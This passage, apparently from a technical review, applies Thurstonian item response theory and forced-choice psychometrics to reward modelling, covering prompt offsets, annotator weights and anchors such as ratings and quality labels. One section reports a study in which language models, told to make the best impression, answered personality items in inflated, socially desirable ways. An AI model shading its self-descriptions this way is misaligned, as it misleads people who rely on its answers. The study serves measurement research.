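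Several of these explanations can be true at once. The last test uses the best available responses because a negative correlation among ordinary ones doesn't show that helpfulness and harmlessness must conflict. Most existing responses to a harmful request may have only one of these qualities, even though a better writer could produce one that does reasonably well on both.

Ratings can also be biased. If some annotators rate everything generously, all qualities will seem correlated, and Chan points out that researchers can use ipsative data to control such response biases. A gap between the correlations in ratings and in choices could therefore come from generous raters instead of from differences between prompts that choices don't record. If each annotator rated responses to many prompts, researchers could estimate that generosity and remove its effect. Using different annotators for each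 quality would prevent a good impression of one quality from raising the rating of another.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides some of the necessary data by adding preferences to a dataset of ratings. But helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly vary between prompts, so removing each prompt's average would change little, and the dataset would be a weak test of what relative scoring loses.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) has a more promising design. Its prompts come in sets of three on the same topic: one benign, one malicious and one that could be either. Four annotators rated responses separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and for severity of harm, from 0 to 3. With several rated responses to every prompt, researchers could calculate how the two qualities vary together within and between prompts.

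## Thurstonian item response theory and its transfer to reward models

Rating each response separately would supply much of the information that choices between two responses leave out. Psychologists have also tried to learn more from the choices by replacing point counts with a model of how people choose. The best-established model is Thurstonian item response theory (Thurstonian IRT), which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue solves the problem of ipsative scores. It can recover a person's trait level from choices alone, but only if the questionnaire meets certain conditions. Its value for reward models depends on whether preference data meet the same conditions.

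### From utilities to choices

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each option has a psychological value for a person, its utility, and that people choose the option with the higher utility. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares connect these utilities to traits. If statement i measures trait a, its utility for a person is

t_i = μ_i + λ_i η_a + ε_i.

Here μ_i is the statement's average utility across people, η_a is the person's standing on the trait, and λ_i is the loading, which is how strongly the utility depends on the trait. The error ε_i covers everything else about this person and this statement, and its variance is ψ_i². Traits have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population.

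Suppose a person compares statement i with statement k, which measures trait b. The person chooses i if t_i is larger than t_k. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens with probability

P(i over k) = Φ((−γ + λ_iη_a − λ_kη_b)/√(ψ_i² + ψ_k²)).

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The threshold γ equals μ_k − μ_i, so it is positive when statement k is more popular than statement i. Without the traits, everyone would have the same probability of choosing i, and the model would be very close to Bradley–Terry.

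Researchers first estimate the thresholds and loadings from many people's choices. They then look for the trait scores that best explain each person's choices, given how the traits are distributed and correlated in the population. Some earlier forced-choice models assumed that the statements' properties were already known, for instance from ratings, so researchers could not use those models to rescore existing questionnaires.

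### How the model recovers level

Suppose one person scores 1 on both sociability and carefulness, and another scores −1 on both. They differ only in level, so point counts can't distinguish them. The table shows how often each would choose the sociable statement over the careful one if there is no threshold and both errors have a variance of 1.

| Loadings of the two statements | Person with traits 1 and 1 | Person with traits −1 and −1 |
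|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

With equal loadings, a higher level raises both utilities by the same amount and the choice doesn't change. If the loadings are 1 and 0.5, a higher level raises the utility of the sociable statement twice as much as that of the other statement. In the last row, the second statement is keyed in the opposite direction, like "I often overlook details", so a higher level makes the first statement more attractive and the second less.

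The size of this effect determines how long a questionnaire has to be. Suppose the two traits always rise and fall together, so that their level is the only unknown. For someone near the average, each choice contributes information equal to about 0.64 times the squared effect of the level, and a reliability of 0.8 requires total information of 4. Loadings of 1 and 0.5 give an effect of 0.5/√2, so the questionnaire needs about 50 choices. Opposite keying gives an effect of 2/√2, so it needs about four. With equal loadings, the effect is zero and no number of choices would be enough.

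### The customer-contact study

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested the model on the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, which employers use for jobs in sales and customer service. It measures 16 traits with 128 positively keyed statements in 32 blocks of four. Respondents rate each statement in a block from 1 to 5, then mark the ones most and least like them, so each person supplies both ratings and forced choices about the same statements.

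The researchers scored the answers of 610 people in four ways. They summed the ratings, fitted an ordinary item response model to the ratings, counted points for the forced choices, and fitted Thurstonian IRT to the forced choices. They also scored 219 call centre operators in the same four ways to see how well the scores predicted a performance bonus. All scores are in standard deviations from the average.

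| Result | Ratings, summed | Ratings, item response model | Forced choices, points | Forced choices, Thurstonian IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people's averages over 16 traits | −1.56 to 1.44 | −1.26 to 1.49 | −0.13 to 0.12 | −1.22 to 1.03 |
| Standard deviation of these averages | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Median reliability | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average correlation between traits | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
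| Average correlation with the bonus | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Counting points gave everyone almost the same average score, which was near zero but not exactly zero because the researchers standardised each trait separately. Thurstonian IRT restored most of the variation between people's averages. One respondent had below-average ratings on most traits, but point counting raised most of their scores to offset a few very low ones. Their Thurstonian IRT profile stayed close to the ratings.

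The four main principal components of the ratings were conscientiousness, dominance, agreeableness, and a combination of adaptability and dynamism. Point counts instead produced components that contrasted traits, such as drive versus agreeableness. Thurstonian IRT recovered the original four, though perhaps with some remaining contrast. On its dominance component, persuasiveness had a weight of 0.88 and self-control −0.84, compared with 0.55 and −0.52 in the summed ratings.

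No trait had a negative correlation with the bonus in the ratings. In the point counts, flexibility correlated −0.21 and persuasiveness −0.13, both statistically significant, because negative correlations had to balance the positive correlations of other traits. In the Thurstonian IRT scores, these two correlations shrank to −0.05 and −0.03, and all five significant correlations were positive. The average correlation was 0.09, still well below the 0.15 for ratings. Self-control, for example, correlated 0.21 with the bonus in the ratings but only 0.09 in the Thurstonian IRT scores.

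These results show that Thurstonian IRT scores can vary in level, but not that each person received the right level. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares report that whole profiles moved closer to the ratings, with a median distance of 3.02 instead of 3.91. But the order of people on single traits hardly came closer, since the median correlation between forced choices and ratings was 0.68 with point counts and summed ratings and 0.70 with the two item response models. The model was also too large for the researchers to calculate how well it fitted the data.

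The reliabilities may also be too high. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares estimated them from directional information, which measures how much the choices reveal about one trait at a time. *Statistical foundations of person parameter estimation in the Thurstonian IRT model* (Yousfi, 2024) shows that directional information is unsuitable for measuring precision unless the Fisher information matrix is diagonal. This matrix describes what the choices reveal about all the traits together, and its off-diagonal entries show where uncertainty about one trait depends on another.

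An extreme case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a questionnaire compares two unrelated traits using only statements with equal loadings. The choices then depend only on the difference between the traits, and even perfect knowledge of that difference would give each trait a reliability of 0.5. The reliability estimated from directional information would still approach 1 for both traits as the questionnaire got longer, because each trait's diagonal entry grows with the number of choices. The customer-contact questionnaire is far less extreme, since it has 16 traits and unequal loadings, but all its statements have the same keying.

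### Simulations with few and many traits

In a simulation, researchers know everyone's true traits and can compare the estimates with them. In *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019) simulated people ranking three statements per block, with each trait appearing in nine or more blocks. The table gives their results for nine blocks per trait and loadings between 0.65 and 0.95 in absolute value. Reliability here is the squared correlation between true and estimated scores. In the tests with mixed keying, half of the loadings are negative.

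| Number of traits | True correlation between traits | Reliability, equal keying | Average correlation of estimated scores, equal keying | Reliability, mixed keying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.44 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.44 | −0.40 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.73 | −0.22 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 30 | as in a workplace test | 0.91 | correct on average | 0.92 |

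Scores that sum to a constant would have average correlations of −0.5 for three traits, −0.25 for five and −0.03 for thirty. When the traits were unrelated, the estimates from equally keyed items came close to these values, so the scores were still partly ipsative. Tripling the number of blocks helped only somewhat, raising reliability from 0.56 to 0.73 for five traits that all correlate 0.3.

The model did much better with thirty traits, especially when they had the mixture of positive and negative correlations found in a real workplace test. When all thirty traits correlated at 0.3 with one another, the model almost completely failed to recover those correlations, but Bürkner and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. The thirty-trait results come from one simulated dataset per condition, whereas those for three and five traits are averages over up to 100.

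Mixed keying was accurate, but the model was sometimes hard to fit. With five traits and 27 blocks per trait, Mplus, the program Brown and Maydeu-Olivares used, found a solution in only 28 to 38% of runs when the traits were uncorrelated, had correlations of 0.3, or had correlations taken from a personality test. Stan, a slower program for Bayesian statistics, did not have this problem.

Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, tested intermediate numbers of traits between five and thirty and used lower loadings. They found an average loading of 0.5 in the NEO-PI-R, a widely used personality questionnaire. With loadings like these, reliability stayed below 0.80 even for thirty traits. In the best realistic case with equal keying, the typical error was 0.46 standard deviations. The 95% interval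 for an average person therefore runs from −0.90 to 0.90, a range that includes 63% of the population.

They also tested directly how well level was recovered, by correlating people's true averages over all traits with their estimated averages. Under equal keying, this correlation never exceeded 0.85, even with thirty traits and high loadings. When the traits were unrelated, it was low, and adding traits didn't improve it.

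This finding is compatible with the good results for thirty unrelated traits. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/√30, or about 0.18, so people hardly differ in average level. A model can get that level wrong and still estimate each trait well, which is Baron's old argument for ipsative tests with many scales.

When the traits are correlated, the level does vary, and Thurstonian IRT can partly infer it from the shape of the profile. Suppose traits 1 and 2 correlate 0.5 and trait 3 is unrelated to both. Someone who scores higher on trait 1 than on trait 3 probably also scores high on trait 2, and so has an above-average level. Schulte and colleagues conclude that most of the information about level comes from such correlations, and much less from differences in loadings. To that extent, the level is predicted from what is typical in the population, and the prediction will be misleading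 for a person whose traits don't follow the usual pattern.

Studies with real questionnaires don't clearly favour Thurstonian IRT over point counts. Schulte and colleagues cite several that found it about as valid or somewhat better. In another study they cite, the average correlation with job performance was 0.38 for point counts and 0.00 for Thurstonian IRT scores from the same questionnaire.

### Opposite keying and equal desirability

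Mixed keying would solve most of these problems, but it conflicts with the main reason for using forced choice in hiring, which is that applicants can't flatter themselves if both statements in a pair are equally desirable. If one statement is "I finish what I start" and the other is "I am easily upset", almost every applicant will choose the first. The pair then provides little information about their traits, and the high accuracy in simulations, where people choose by their traits alone, won't carry over to hiring.

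Renaming a trait so that its direction reverses doesn't solve the problem. If a test measures neuroticism, "I am easily upset" is positively keyed, so pairing it with "I finish what I start" counts as equal keying. The pairs that match in desirability are then the oppositely keyed ones. Schulte and colleagues point out that a precise estimate of a trait needs both equally and oppositely keyed comparisons, so reversing the trait only moves the mismatch in desirability from the oppositely keyed pairs to the equally keyed ones.

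Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, looks for a way out through test design. For a pair of statements with loadings λ₁ and λ₂, the most that a comparison can reveal about the average of the two traits is

(λ₁ − λ₂)²/(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²),

and the most it can reveal about their difference is

(λ₁ + λ₂)²/(4(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)).

| Loadings | Information about the average | Information about the difference |
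|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 3.56 | 0 |

Opposite keying provides about 44 times as much information about the average as the unequal loadings in the middle row. These information values are upper limits that no real answer format quite reaches. Bürkner proves that the best possible design for a balanced test has half the pairs equally keyed and half oppositely keyed. In an example with five traits and 20 pairs, the best design has an average standard error of 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the best design with equal keying only.

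Even so, Bürkner concludes that a test with equal keying can be accurate enough for decisions about individuals. One design that would reach a reliability of 0.8 has 90 pairs, ten traits with some negative correlations, and five answer options instead of two. Its loadings average 0.8 and differ by 0.2 within each pair. These requirements are demanding, since loadings in the NEO-PI-R average only 0.5. Larger differences in loadings would help statistically, but a statement with a very low loading mostly reflects something the test doesn't measure. The model also remains least accurate for people whose average across traits is very high or very low, and employers often most want to identify these people.

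### Language models as respondents

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* uses Thurstonian IRT with language models as the respondents. The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to answer as 50 invented personas with known scores on five broad personality traits. For each persona, each model first rated 60 statements separately, then compared them in 30 pairs matched for desirability. It used a seven-point scale to mark which statement in a pair fitted the persona better and by how much.

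The models answered both versions twice, once instructed to be honest and once to make the best possible impression. The second instruction shifted the rating scores in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, but only four of the 45 shifts were statistically significant in the pairs. The pairs recovered the personas' intended traits somewhat less well than the ratings, though most of the correlations were still at least 0.5.

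Another possible explanation for the smaller shifts is how the statements are keyed. Twelve of the 30 pairs have opposite keying, and all twelve include a statement about neuroticism. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure", which is negatively keyed for neuroticism. If we reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability, all 30 pairs become equally keyed. The questionnaire then has five traits and equal keying, the kind of design that stayed partly ipsative in the simulations. The scoring model also starts by assuming that the traits are unrelated, so it can't use typical correlations between them to infer a persona's level.

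Making a good impression means looking more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, open and emotionally stable all at once, which mainly raises the average score across the five traits. Equally keyed pairs barely register a change in that average. The smaller shifts may therefore mean that the pairs missed much of the flattery, rather than that the models described the personas more honestly. The researchers checked that the scores still matched the personas trait by trait, but partly ipsative scores can pass that check. A better test would be to correlate the personas' true and estimated averages, as Schulte and colleagues did with simulated people.

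### Annotators as respondents

To use Thurstonian IRT for reward modelling, developers would treat the annotator as the respondent. Traits would then describe how strongly each annotator values particular qualities. The utility of response y to prompt x for annotator p could be

u_p(x, y) = m(x, y) + η_p1 a₁(x, y) + η_p2 a₂(x, y) + … + c(x) + ε.

Here m is the average annotator's reward, c(x) is the prompt offset, and a₁ and a₂ are the response's scores on qualities such as accuracy and brevity. These scores act as loadings because they determine how strongly the response's utility depends on each of the annotator's traits. The trait η_p1 measures how much more or less than average the annotator values accuracy. This adaptation is an inference from the questionnaire model, and several of that model's requirements become easier or harder to meet.

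Developers would need many choices from each annotator and a record of who made them. In the customer-contact questionnaire, each person's answers provide five comparisons in each of 32 blocks, or 160 in total. In the simulations, each person measured on thirty traits made 270 comparisons. With only one comparison per person, a dataset provides almost no information about any individual, however many people took part. If annotators label a few dozen pairs each, the data might be enough to measure two or three traits, but not thirty.

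The loadings are also hard to estimate, because each response in preference data usually has too few labels. Developers would therefore have to score the responses on each quality beforehand, using human ratings or a separate model. Errors in those scores would carry over to the estimates of annotators' traits. A single score for helpfulness would also fail if annotators understood "helpfulness" differently.

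The conflict over keying is much less serious because annotators judge responses, not themselves. Suppose one annotator gives accuracy and brevity a weight of 1 each, another gives them 0.25 each, and all errors have a variance of 1. These weights include both the average annotator's preference and the individual trait.

| Pair of responses | Annotator with weights of 1 | Annotator with weights of 0.25 |
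|---|---|---|
| Each response is ahead by 1 on one quality | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One response is ahead by 1 on both qualities | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The first row corresponds to equal keying and shows only the difference between an annotator's weights. The second row, which gives the probability of choosing the better response, corresponds to opposite keying. It shows the sum of the weights, so it separates the two annotators. Oppositely keyed pairs are common in preference data, and developers don't have to match the responses for desirability. They therefore don't need many traits to make up for equal keying, as test designers do.

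They should still avoid very one-sided pairs. If one response is ahead by 5 on both qualities, the two annotators choose it about 100% and 96% of the time, so the annotators are hard to tell apart. Keeping only nearly tied pairs is no better, because it removes most of the pairs in which one response wins on both qualities.

Thurstonian IRT also assumes that everyone chooses by the same process and with the same amount of error. If annotators differ in consistency, the unit of each annotator's weights is again unknown, and low weights may reflect either weak preferences or inconsistent choices. The ratio between two of an annotator's weights is safer to interpret, because greater inconsistency shrinks the effect of both by the same factor.

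Differences in attention could distort that ratio too. In a study that Bürkner and colleagues cite, people thought aloud while ranking three short statements, and 76% reported no difficulty keeping all three in mind. Keeping two long responses in mind is harder. If an annotator often misses factual errors but always notices length, the model will represent this annotator as caring little about accuracy.

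### Reward models that allow annotators to differ

Some reward models already allow for differences between annotators in other ways. Liu, Lu and Sun let the unit depend on characteristics such as age, so one annotator's choices can be more consistent than another's, but the two annotators can't differ in which responses they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of utilities for each response without knowing who made which choice, so their method can show that people disagree but not where an individual annotator falls in that range.

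Luo and colleagues' method of combining components for individual users is closer to Thurstonian IRT. They fix the components first and then weight them using a few of the user's labelled pairs, much as a psychologist fixes the loadings before scoring a respondent. Unlike Thurstonian IRT, they constrain the weights to add up to one, so the weights would be ipsative even if the user's choices contained information about level.

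A network could also learn the qualities and the annotators' weights together, so developers wouldn't have to score the responses. But the annotators' choices wouldn't determine a unique set of scores and weights. Doubling a quality's scores and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every choice probability the same, and so does replacing two qualities with suitable mixtures of them. This doesn't affect predictions of a user's next choice, but it matters when reporting that one group of annotators values safety more than another. Researchers using Thurstonian IRT deal with this by deciding in advance which statements measure which trait and fixing the variance of each trait.

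### Why the prompt offset stays unknown

With enough choices and well-chosen pairs, a model of this kind could estimate what individual annotators value, but not a prompt's offset, which still cancels in every comparison. Bürkner's general rule is that if both options depend on the same trait, its effect on the choice is proportional to the difference between their loadings. The offset has a loading of 1 for both responses, so the difference is zero and the choices contain no information about the offset, however many annotators there are.

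By the same rule, the model could show that someone values accuracy twice as much as brevity, but not how satisfied they are with the chatbot overall.

Unequal loadings can recover a person's level, but a similar approach would not recover a prompt's. Suppose each step in difficulty lowers the quality of a weak language model's responses by 2 and that of a strong model's by 1. The strong model's lead then grows by 1 with each step. Which prompts have the larger lead could be inferred from annotators' choices, but the prompts' levels could not, because other assumptions predict the same lead.

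| Change per step in difficulty | Weak model | Strong model | Strong model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get worse | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Only the weak model gets worse | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Only the strong model changes, and gets better | 0 | +1 | +1 |

All three rows fit the choices equally well, but average quality falls with difficulty in the first two and rises in the third. A questionnaire avoids this problem because its statements measure different traits, and researchers can estimate the loadings from the correlations among people's choices across many blocks. Responses to one prompt all share the same offset, so there is no second trait to compare that offset with.

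## Ratings, anchors, cross-prompt comparisons and graded answers as remedies

Annotators' choices between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal the prompt's offset or the unit of each annotator's preferences, however many choices they make. To determine these, developers need an anchor, or information from outside those choices. Psychologists have tried several kinds of anchor in questionnaires, and each has a rough counterpart in reward modelling. The parallels in this table are an inference from how each kind of data works.

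| Remedy | In questionnaires | In reward modelling | Zero point | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Some statements rated singly | Responses rated singly | Yes | Yes, points on the rating scale |
| Yes-or-no labels | "True of me" or "not true of me" | "Safe" or "unsafe" | Yes | No |
| Linked comparisons | Statements that recur in several blocks | Comparisons between responses to different prompts | Shared by all prompts, but arbitrary | No |
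| Graded preferences | How much better one statement fits | "Slightly better" or "much better" | No | Only if people use the grades alike |

These remedies have a price, which is easiest to see with ratings. Suppose that, apart from random error,

rating = prompt's level + response's advantage + annotator's generosity.

If one annotator rates two responses to the same prompt, subtracting one rating from the other removes the annotator's generosity, but it also removes the responses' overall level of quality. Pairwise comparisons omit both for the same reason. A developer who uses ratings to recover the level also brings back the annotator's generosity, unless they can estimate that generosity separately.

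### Ratings mixed with choices

Xiao, Liu and Li (2017), in *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, simulated questionnaires that mix choices between two statements with five-point ratings of single statements. They scored the choices with Thurstonian IRT and the ratings with the graded response model, an item response model for ordered answers. Both models use the same traits, so both kinds of answer add information about them. Each rating replaced a pair, so the number of questions stayed constant. The table shows the reliability of the estimated trait scores.

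| Traits | Questions | Oppositely keyed pairs | No ratings | 20% ratings | 40% ratings | 60% ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | none | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 20 | none | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 20 | 20% of questions | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 50 | none | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 50 | 20% of questions | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Without ratings or opposite keying, doubling the two-trait questionnaire from 10 to 20 questions barely improved reliability. Equally keyed pairs mainly measure the difference between the traits. The simulated traits correlate 0.2, so even perfect knowledge of their difference would give each trait a reliability of only (1 − 0.2)/2, or 0.4. A rating depends on only one trait, and once the difference is known, information about either trait helps to estimate both. Replacing four of the 20 pairs with ratings raised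 reliability to 0.62, slightly more than making four pairs oppositely keyed did.

Ratings also made the model easier to fit. With two traits, ten questions and no opposite keying, the program found a solution for 83 of 100 simulated datasets without ratings, 94 with 20% ratings and all 100 with 40%. The version without ratings did worst despite having an advantage, since the researchers had to supply the true loadings of two statements, which they wouldn't know in practice.

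Xiao and colleagues conclude that a 20% share of ratings is usually sufficient. That share brings the largest gain for two traits, but a reliability of 0.62 is still low for decisions about individuals. The simulated respondents also had no rating biases, so the gains are the most that ratings can add. For real tests, the researchers recommend rating only statements with low social desirability, because applicants have less reason to fake those answers.

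Developers of a reward model could assume that a rating equals a + b × reward, plus error. Suppose comparisons put one response 1.5 units of reward ahead of another, and an annotator rates them 4 and 3. One rating point then corresponds to 1.5 units of reward. If two responses to a second prompt are also 1.5 units apart, and the annotator rates the better one 2, the other should get about 1. One rating is therefore enough to place the second pair two points below the first. Real ratings are noisier, but the model pools information from similar prompts, so it might need fewer than one rating per prompt.

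Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models benefit from training on each prompt's correct average rating. *HelpSteer2-Preference* supplies both ratings and preferences, but its helpfulness ratings may be a weak anchor because they hardly vary between prompts. Ratings provide a zero point only if annotators judge each response against a fixed description of the scale rather than against the other response.

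### Yes-or-no labels and quality levels

A simpler anchor is a label that shows whether a response is acceptable. Developers can model the probability of a "yes" as σ(r(x, y)), which treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary response whose reward is always zero. Adding the same offset to every reward for a prompt then changes the loss. Suppose two acceptable responses to a prompt have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. Their total label loss is 0.60. Subtracting 3 from both rewards raises it to 3.89 but leaves the pairwise comparison loss unchanged.

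Adding 3 to both rewards instead lowers the label loss to 0.04. The labels show that both responses belong above zero, but not how far above. Labels are most informative near the dividing line, where each carries about 5.5 times as much information about the level as at a reward of 3. They also don't determine the unit, since a reward of 3 still means only that annotators would say "yes" about 95% of the time.

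*Safe RLHF* was an early use of this idea. Annotators chose the more harmful of two responses and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a model to give every response a harm score C, using the usual comparison loss plus −log σ(C) for each unsafe response and −log σ(−C) for each safe one. Unsafe responses therefore tend to score above zero and safe ones below, so the researchers could limit the average harm score during policy training. This limit would have no fixed meaning if the model had been trained only on comparisons within prompts.

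This zero point is only as stable as the annotators' standard. If they accept a mediocre proof because the problem is hard but reject an equally flawed answer to an easy question, the zero point shifts between prompts. Annotators may apply a written definition of "unsafe" more consistently across prompts than a general idea of a good answer.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses three levels: good, normal and bad. Its reward model is a language model that assigns probabilities to the scores 1 to 9. The probability of a preference is the chance that a score drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response:

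P(chosen over rejected) = Σₛ p₊(s) × Σₜ₍ₜ<ₛ₎ p₋(t).

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of each score for the chosen and the rejected response. Limiting the scale to nine scores doesn't by itself provide an anchor. If the model is certain that the chosen response deserves a 9 and the rejected one an 8, the probability that the chosen response scores higher is 1, but scores of 2 and 1 give the same result.

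The quality labels separate these cases by steering bad responses towards scores of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. For pairs with different labels, the researchers widened the permitted combinations so that training would keep pushing the two scores apart. They also trained on pairs without quality labels. The table compares 32-billion-parameter versions of the model.

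| Measure | Preferences only | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error for the three quality levels | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| RewardBench | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| RMB | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.1 | 67.3 |

Calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, fell by half, which is a clear improvement. Results were mixed on the benchmarks in the last four rows, which mostly test whether a model can pick the better response to a prompt. An anchor mainly adds information about level, so it doesn't necessarily improve the order within a prompt. The researchers attribute the losses to noisy labels, since an AI system assigned most of the general labels with only simple manual correction.

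They also scored 100 good and 100 bad responses that experts had selected. The version trained only on preferences already scored most of the good ones above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5. This agrees with the finding that reward models can learn useful levels without any signal for them, though a language model also encodes some information about what a 2 or a 9 means before this training. Adding the quality labels moved the two groups much further apart, with the good responses shifting towards 7 to 9 and the bad ones towards 1 to 3.

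### Linked blocks

Developers could also keep using comparisons but include some between responses to different prompts. Psychologists have a similar problem when each statement appears in only one block, because they can't tell from the choices how the average utilities of statements in different blocks compare.

In *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, Jansen and Schulze (2023) reanalysed a study in which people had compared all 105 pairs of 15 adjectives describing conscientiousness. From these data, they extracted three different sets of five triplets, as if each person had seen only those triplets. People's scores from the three sets correlated −0.42, 0.91 and 0.87 with their scores from all the pairs.

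To fit each set, the researchers had to fix the loading and average utility of one adjective per block. They set these average utilities to zero, although four of the five adjectives had nonzero values in the analysis of all the pairs. Setting the reward of one reference response per prompt to zero is much the same step, and it fixes every offset by convention rather than by measurement.

Comparing every pair of statements avoids this problem but soon becomes impractical, since 30 statements make 435 pairs. A linked design needs far fewer comparisons. *Simulating data and estimating Thurstonian IRT and factor models with ThurMod* (Jansen, 2026) starts with 30 statements in ten separate triplets. An extra triplet with statements from three different blocks joins those blocks, leaving two fewer separate groups. Four extra triplets leave two groups, and a fifth joins them. The comparisons then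 determine 29 independent differences, the most that 30 statements can have.

One constant remains free, because adding the same number to all 30 utilities changes no choice. Linking also doesn't recover a respondent's own level if all loadings are equal, however the statements are grouped into blocks.

For a dataset of 10,000 prompts with two responses each, linking all the prompts would take at least 9,999 comparisons between prompts, which would about double the number of labels. If the prompts were linked in a single chain, errors would also add up along it. If each link has an independent error with the same variance, the estimated offset between two prompts 100 links apart has 100 times the variance of a single link.

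A reward model might need fewer links because it learns from features that many prompts share. The linear model described earlier subtracts 1 for each factual error and adds u for a hard prompt, and comparisons within prompts could not distinguish between different values of u. If annotators instead compare an error-free response to an easy prompt with a response to a hard prompt that has three errors, the reward difference is 3 − u. The model then predicts that they will choose the first response 95% of the time if u = 0, 50% if u = 3 and 12% if u = 5, so many such comparisons would determine u.

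### Comparisons across prompts in reward modelling

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested cross-prompt comparisons with simulated annotators. They generated responses with six language models and trained reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs. In one version, both responses in a pair answered the same prompt. In the other, the researchers drew both at random from the whole dataset. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with added errors that were more frequent when its two scores were close. The researchers then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt and scored the picks with the model that had supplied the labels.

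Training on pairs from different prompts led to better picks. The researchers traced this to variety in scores by scoring ten responses per prompt and comparing two ways of choosing a pair. With the two middle responses, training on pairs from the same prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairs from different prompts helped a great deal. With the best and worst responses, pairs from different prompts had little advantage. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were nearly as similar in score as the two middle ones.

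The benefit in these results came from pairs with larger differences, which are easier to label correctly. In the simulation, the better response won 55% of the time with a score gap of 0.2 and 88% with a gap of 2. The results don't show that the reward levels became more accurate, because picking the best response to one prompt doesn't depend on the level. The labels across prompts also depended on the levels of the reward model that supplied them. If that model was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its training data didn't fix those levels.

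The study also tried labelling each response separately as a winner or a loser and training a classifier to predict the label. This usually worked better than a Bradley–Terry model, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With pairs from the same prompt, half of each prompt's labels are wins, so an ideal classifier gives every prompt an average winning probability of one half. This fixes the offset, but the scores are nearly centred and so contain almost no information about the prompt's level. If responses are compared with responses to other prompts, a prompt with better responses has a larger share of winning labels, and the classifier can learn its level.

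Some methods compare responses only within a prompt, though their terminology may suggest otherwise. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a critique of a single response and then score it. For each preference pair, the model writes several critiques and scores of the chosen response and several of the rejected one. Training rewards each score for the chosen response according to how far it tends to exceed the scores for the rejected response. The paper calls these comparisons "intergroup", but both groups belong to the same prompt, so adding one point to every score for that prompt wouldn't change the comparisons. A response keeps its score whichever other responses it is compared with, which makes scores comparable between sets of candidate responses in that sense, but isn't enough to make them comparable between prompts.

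### Can people compare answers to different questions?

Sun and colleagues' study doesn't show whether people could do the same task, because a reward model supplied the labels. Research on political texts suggests they might be able to. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets in which people had compared texts on one quality at a time. In one dataset, people chose which of two campaign advertisements was more negative about the opposing candidates.

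That dataset has 935 advertisements and 9,489 compared pairs, about 2% of all possible pairs. Each advertisement appeared in about 20 comparisons on average, and the comparisons link all the advertisements in a single network, so one Bradley–Terry model can place them on the same scale. Licht and colleagues contrast this with standard preference datasets for language models, which lack such connections. People's choices were also fairly predictable. Given a few examples, the best language models predicted 81% of the choices about negativity, but only 69% in another dataset about politicians' grandstanding.

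"Which answer is better?" is a much less clear question when the answers respond to different prompts, such as when one is a poem and the other is computer code. An annotator might choose the answer that better fulfills its own request, the one more useful to the world, or the one on the more interesting topic. Each interpretation would give the prompts different offsets.

The question "Which response would cause more harm?" is easier to apply across prompts, because annotators can judge the harm from both responses by the same standard. For helpfulness, annotators could choose the response that does more of what its user asked for. Developers would have to test whether annotators agree and whether their choices form consistent rankings. Developers could begin with closely related prompts, such as two requests to summarise a news article, where people have less reason to interpret the question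 differently.

### What a grade adds

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer a response. In the ordinal version of Thurstonian IRT, a person compares the difference in utility they feel with a series of thresholds and picks the corresponding grade. If the model predicts a difference of Δ and the random error has standard deviation ϕ, the probability of grade k is

P(grade k) = Φ((τₖ − Δ)/ϕ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − Δ)/ϕ),

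where τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the lower and upper thresholds of the grade. With only two grades and one threshold, this is the ordinary model of choice.

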